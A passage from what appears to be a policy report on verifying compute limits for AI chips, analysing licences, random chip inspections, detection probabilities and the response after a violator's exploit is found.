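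Intel did not know who had posted the key or how they had obtained it. The key may have been calculated rather than stolen. Crosby and colleagues had shown that an attacker with 40 suitable pairs of device keys could work out the master key in seconds. A 2024 conference programme from the CCC, a German hackers' club, lists a talk by two people who say they derived it themselves.

Chip licences that use public-key signatures avoid that mathematical weakness, because opening chips, however many, would not reveal the regulator's private key. But stealing that key would have much the same effect as the HDCP leak. A violator with the key could sign its own licences and leave out the minimum firmware version, which would also defeat the forced update.

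### Closing a site and replacing chips

When a chip ignores both updates and expired licences, the regulator has to use measures that don't depend on the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) favours concentrating chips in a few facilities, where an operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. Where no check gives enough assurance, the chips stay off and inspectors continuously verify that they are off. This works whatever the chip's flaw, provided the regulator has the legal authority and someone can enter the building.

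A class break also creates a problem at every other site, because honest owners' chips have the same flaw. If an update can repair it, the regulator can make the update a condition of the weekly licence. If not, owners have the two options that *The Closing Window* (2026) describes for chips that states can no longer trust. They can let inspectors see every job the chips run in full or, as a last resort, disconnect the power. Disconnecting the chips would also end the income from running finished models for customers. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, idling 80,000 chips would cost about $3.8 million a day, so the regulator would come under heavy pressure to accept something weaker.

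Replacing the chips is far too slow to stop a training run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all leading chip designs might take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones came out. Retrofitting the separate monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues propose could be quicker, though developers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this technology. A regulator that wants to have this option after a break therefore has to pay for the devices before one happens.

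### A plan for 100,000 chips

Suppose a declared fleet contains 100,000 H100-class chips that enforce a compute cap and need a new licence every week. One operator has a private exploit that makes the FLOP counters read too low. It uses the exploit on 20,000 chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 145 days. The regulator needs 30 days to stop the run, so the tolerable lag is 115 days.

The operator renews its licences on time, so they reveal nothing. The plan depends on inspectors who visit once a month and test chips picked at random from the whole fleet. If the operator starts its run just after a visit, the inspectors return on about days 30, 60 and 90, and their fourth visit, on day 120, comes too late.

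With five chips per visit, the inspectors test 15 before the deadline. A fifth of the fleet is broken, so each chip tested has an 80% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 15 are sound is 0.8^15, or 3.5%.

| Chips tested each month | Chance of detection in time, perfect test | Chance if the test recognises half of broken chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.5% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 96% |

A designer should plan for the weaker test and have inspectors test ten chips a month. They would then have about a 65% chance of finding the break on the first visit, 88% by the second and 96% by the third. That is 120 tests a year, about an eighth of what Shavit expects one inspector to manage, not counting travel. If the test wrongly flags 1% of sound chips, the regulator will investigate about one false alarm a year.

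Spreading the same number of tests evenly across operators would improve the chance of finding the break in time. Suppose five operators own 20,000 chips each, and the violator uses all of its own. Testing two chips a month at each operator would have a 98% chance of success, compared with 96% for testing ten chips a month drawn from the whole fleet. The advantage would disappear if all five operators conspired and contributed 4,000 chips each.

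The inspectors also have to make sure they are testing real chips. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, the conspirators fooled inspectors with dummy servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone present against names submitted in advance, and to make sure the equipment works. The counter test automatically checks that the equipment works, since a dummy cannot run a job.

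Avellar and Grunewald also rate short-notice requests to send in particular chips as highly effective, though nobody yet uses them to verify export controls.

### The 30 days after an alarm

A positive test starts the 30-day response. One possible schedule, with invented durations, is:

1. Days 1 to 7: inspectors repeat the test and examine five more of the operator's chips. If all of its chips are broken, there is a 97% chance of at least one more positive result. If the first result was a false alarm, the chance is about 5%.
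2. Days 8 to 10: the regulator seeks approval to act. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse.
3. Days 11 to 17: the regulator stops issuing licences to the operator. Any chip with a working licence check stops within a week.
4. Days 18 to 30: the site's electricity meter shows whether the chips have stopped. If they haven't, the regulator obtains whatever court order it needs and has the power cut.

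With 30-day licences, step 3 alone could use up the whole response time. Before any alarm occurs, the regulator should also draft the court papers and agree on who can disconnect the site.

An operator that learns of the alarm may speed up its forbidden run. Suppose the third visit finds the break on day 90, when the run has 55 days left. If the operator moves another 20,000 of its chips to it, the run could finish in about 27 days, before the regulator acts. Inspectors can reduce this risk by routinely taking sampled chips away for testing, so that the operator doesn't learn the result until its licences stop.

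A run that ends early also leaves a partly trained model. If detection came on day 90 and the response took 30 days, the run would have completed 83% of its computation. Shavit argues that exceeding a compute limit by less than a factor of two may have limited consequences, because models improve slowly with additional compute. For the same reason, a model with 83% of its planned compute might be nearly as capable as the finished one.

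A cautious regulator would therefore aim to stop the run by the halfway point. The tolerable lag would then be 42 days, and the regulator could count on only one monthly visit in that time. It would have to test 30 chips per visit instead of 10 to keep the 96% chance of detection.

### Smaller breaks take longer

Using fewer chips would not change a violator's chance of being caught before the run ends. Each test would be less likely to find a broken chip, but the run would take proportionately longer, so inspectors would carry out more tests.

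Let H be the number of FLOP in the run, a the number of FLOP one chip does in a day, m the number of chips the violator uses, and C the number of chips in the fleet. The inspectors test an average of k chips a day and recognise a broken chip with probability s.

- The run lasts H / (a × m) days.
- During the run, the inspectors carry out k × H / (a × m) tests.
- Each test finds the break with chance s × m / C.

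Multiplying the number of tests by the chance per test gives:

expected hits over the whole run = k × s × H / (a × C)

The number of chips the violator uses, m, cancels out because a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days' work by the entire fleet, however the violator spreads it out. The table uses ten tests a month and a test that recognises half of broken chips.

| Chips used | Length of run | Tests during the run | Chance of a hit per test | Expected hits, whole run | Expected hits before the deadline |
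|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 579 days | 193 | 2.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 48 | 10% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 19 | 25% | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 80,000 | 36 days | 12 | 40% | 4.8 | 0.8 |

With 4.8 hits expected, the chance of missing the run altogether is less than 1%. Shavit similarly calculates that, under the snapshot scheme, using fewer chips for longer would improve a violator's chance of evasion by less than 5%.

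The last column matters more, because a hit in the final 30 days comes too late. It shows that large breaks are harder to stop in time than small ones. At 80,000 chips, the regulator has six days to find the break, and inspectors who come monthly would usually not visit in that time. Testing one chip every three days would take about the same number of tests and leave no long gaps between them, but would involve more travel.

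The result also explains why sampling works against smaller runs as well as the largest ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch smuggled chips, since a frontier training run needs so many. For a broken compute cap, the number of chips matters less than the total work, because a violator that uses a tenth as many chips has to hide them for ten times as long to do the same work.

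Running the forbidden job part-time does not change the expected number of detections. If the job takes up half of each chip's time, the run lasts twice as long. A test that detects only current activity is then half as likely to succeed, but inspectors carry out twice as many tests during the run.

All this assumes that inspectors keep sampling at the same rate. If a regulator halved its inspections after a quiet year, it would help a violator running 5,000 chips for 19 months but hardly affect one whose run had already ended. The number of tests also has to grow with the fleet.

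The estimate also assumes that the FLOP needed to do harm stays fixed. If better training methods halve it, the expected hits fall from 4.8 to 2.4 and the chance of missing the whole run rises to 8 or 9%. Using B200s instead of H100-class chips reduces the expected hits slightly more, to 2.1. A slow violator benefits most from better methods because it can adopt them partway through.

Finally, every chip has to be on record. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using makers' sales records to take a census of existing chips that lack built-in rules, and suggests that, ideally, owners could send some of them back for retrofitting. It predicts that a census would reduce unrecorded computing power to roughly the level of other minor sources, such as consumer chips. That would rule out a quick run on unrecorded chips, though perhaps not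 a slow one.

### Four regimes compared

The table shows the same example under four regimes. A careless violator lets its licences lapse and does not falsify reports, while a careful one renews on time and falsifies what it can. Licences in this example last 30 days, with a one-week grace period, because the shorter licences in the plan would mainly speed up the response.

| Regime | Lag, careless violator | Lag, careful violator | What leaves the chip | What still escapes |
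|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully silent | No limit | No limit | Nothing | Any use that nobody publicises or reports |
| Silent, with licences | Up to 37 days | No limit | Licence requests | Broken chips whose owners keep renewing |
| Silent, with licences and ten inspections a month | Up to 37 days | About 46 days on average; 96% within 90 days | Licence requests, and whatever inspectors read on site | Exploits that always pass the test; runs too fast to stop |
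| Full usage reporting | About a day | About a day if the owner cannot falsify the reports; otherwise no limit | Continuous data on operations, network traffic, memory use and power | False reports; forbidden jobs that look permitted |

The figures for inspections assume that the violator starts just after a visit and that the test recognises half of broken chips.

Unlike licences, inspections shorten the detection lag for a careful violator. Without inspections the average lag has no limit, but with 120 tests a year it is about a month and a half, and the chips don't have to send any extra data.

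Full reporting is faster only if the reports are honest. Ansari considers adapting the H100's existing counters the cheapest way to measure compute on the chip, but also the weakest against an adversary. Some violations could go undetected even with accurate counters. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that declares 20% of its computing as training and the rest as serving customers, when the whole site is training one model. Another developer might report consecutive parts of one large run as several unrelated runs. Network traffic data could help expose the false 20% figure, but linking the separate runs requires knowing what passed from one to the next.

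Full reporting also discloses the most. From usage figures alone, without a model's weights or data, a rival could tell when a developer began a large run and roughly how big it was. Within one country, a government may already be able to demand such information from data centres, so reporting adds less intrusion there, and inspectors can use the reports to choose which chips to test. Between rival states, silent chips with licences and inspections require less disclosure and depend less on trustworthy firmware.

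None of the four regimes covers undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects most plausible agreements to cover at least the largest sites, but *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden sites becomes intractable as the facility needed for a dangerous model gets smaller.
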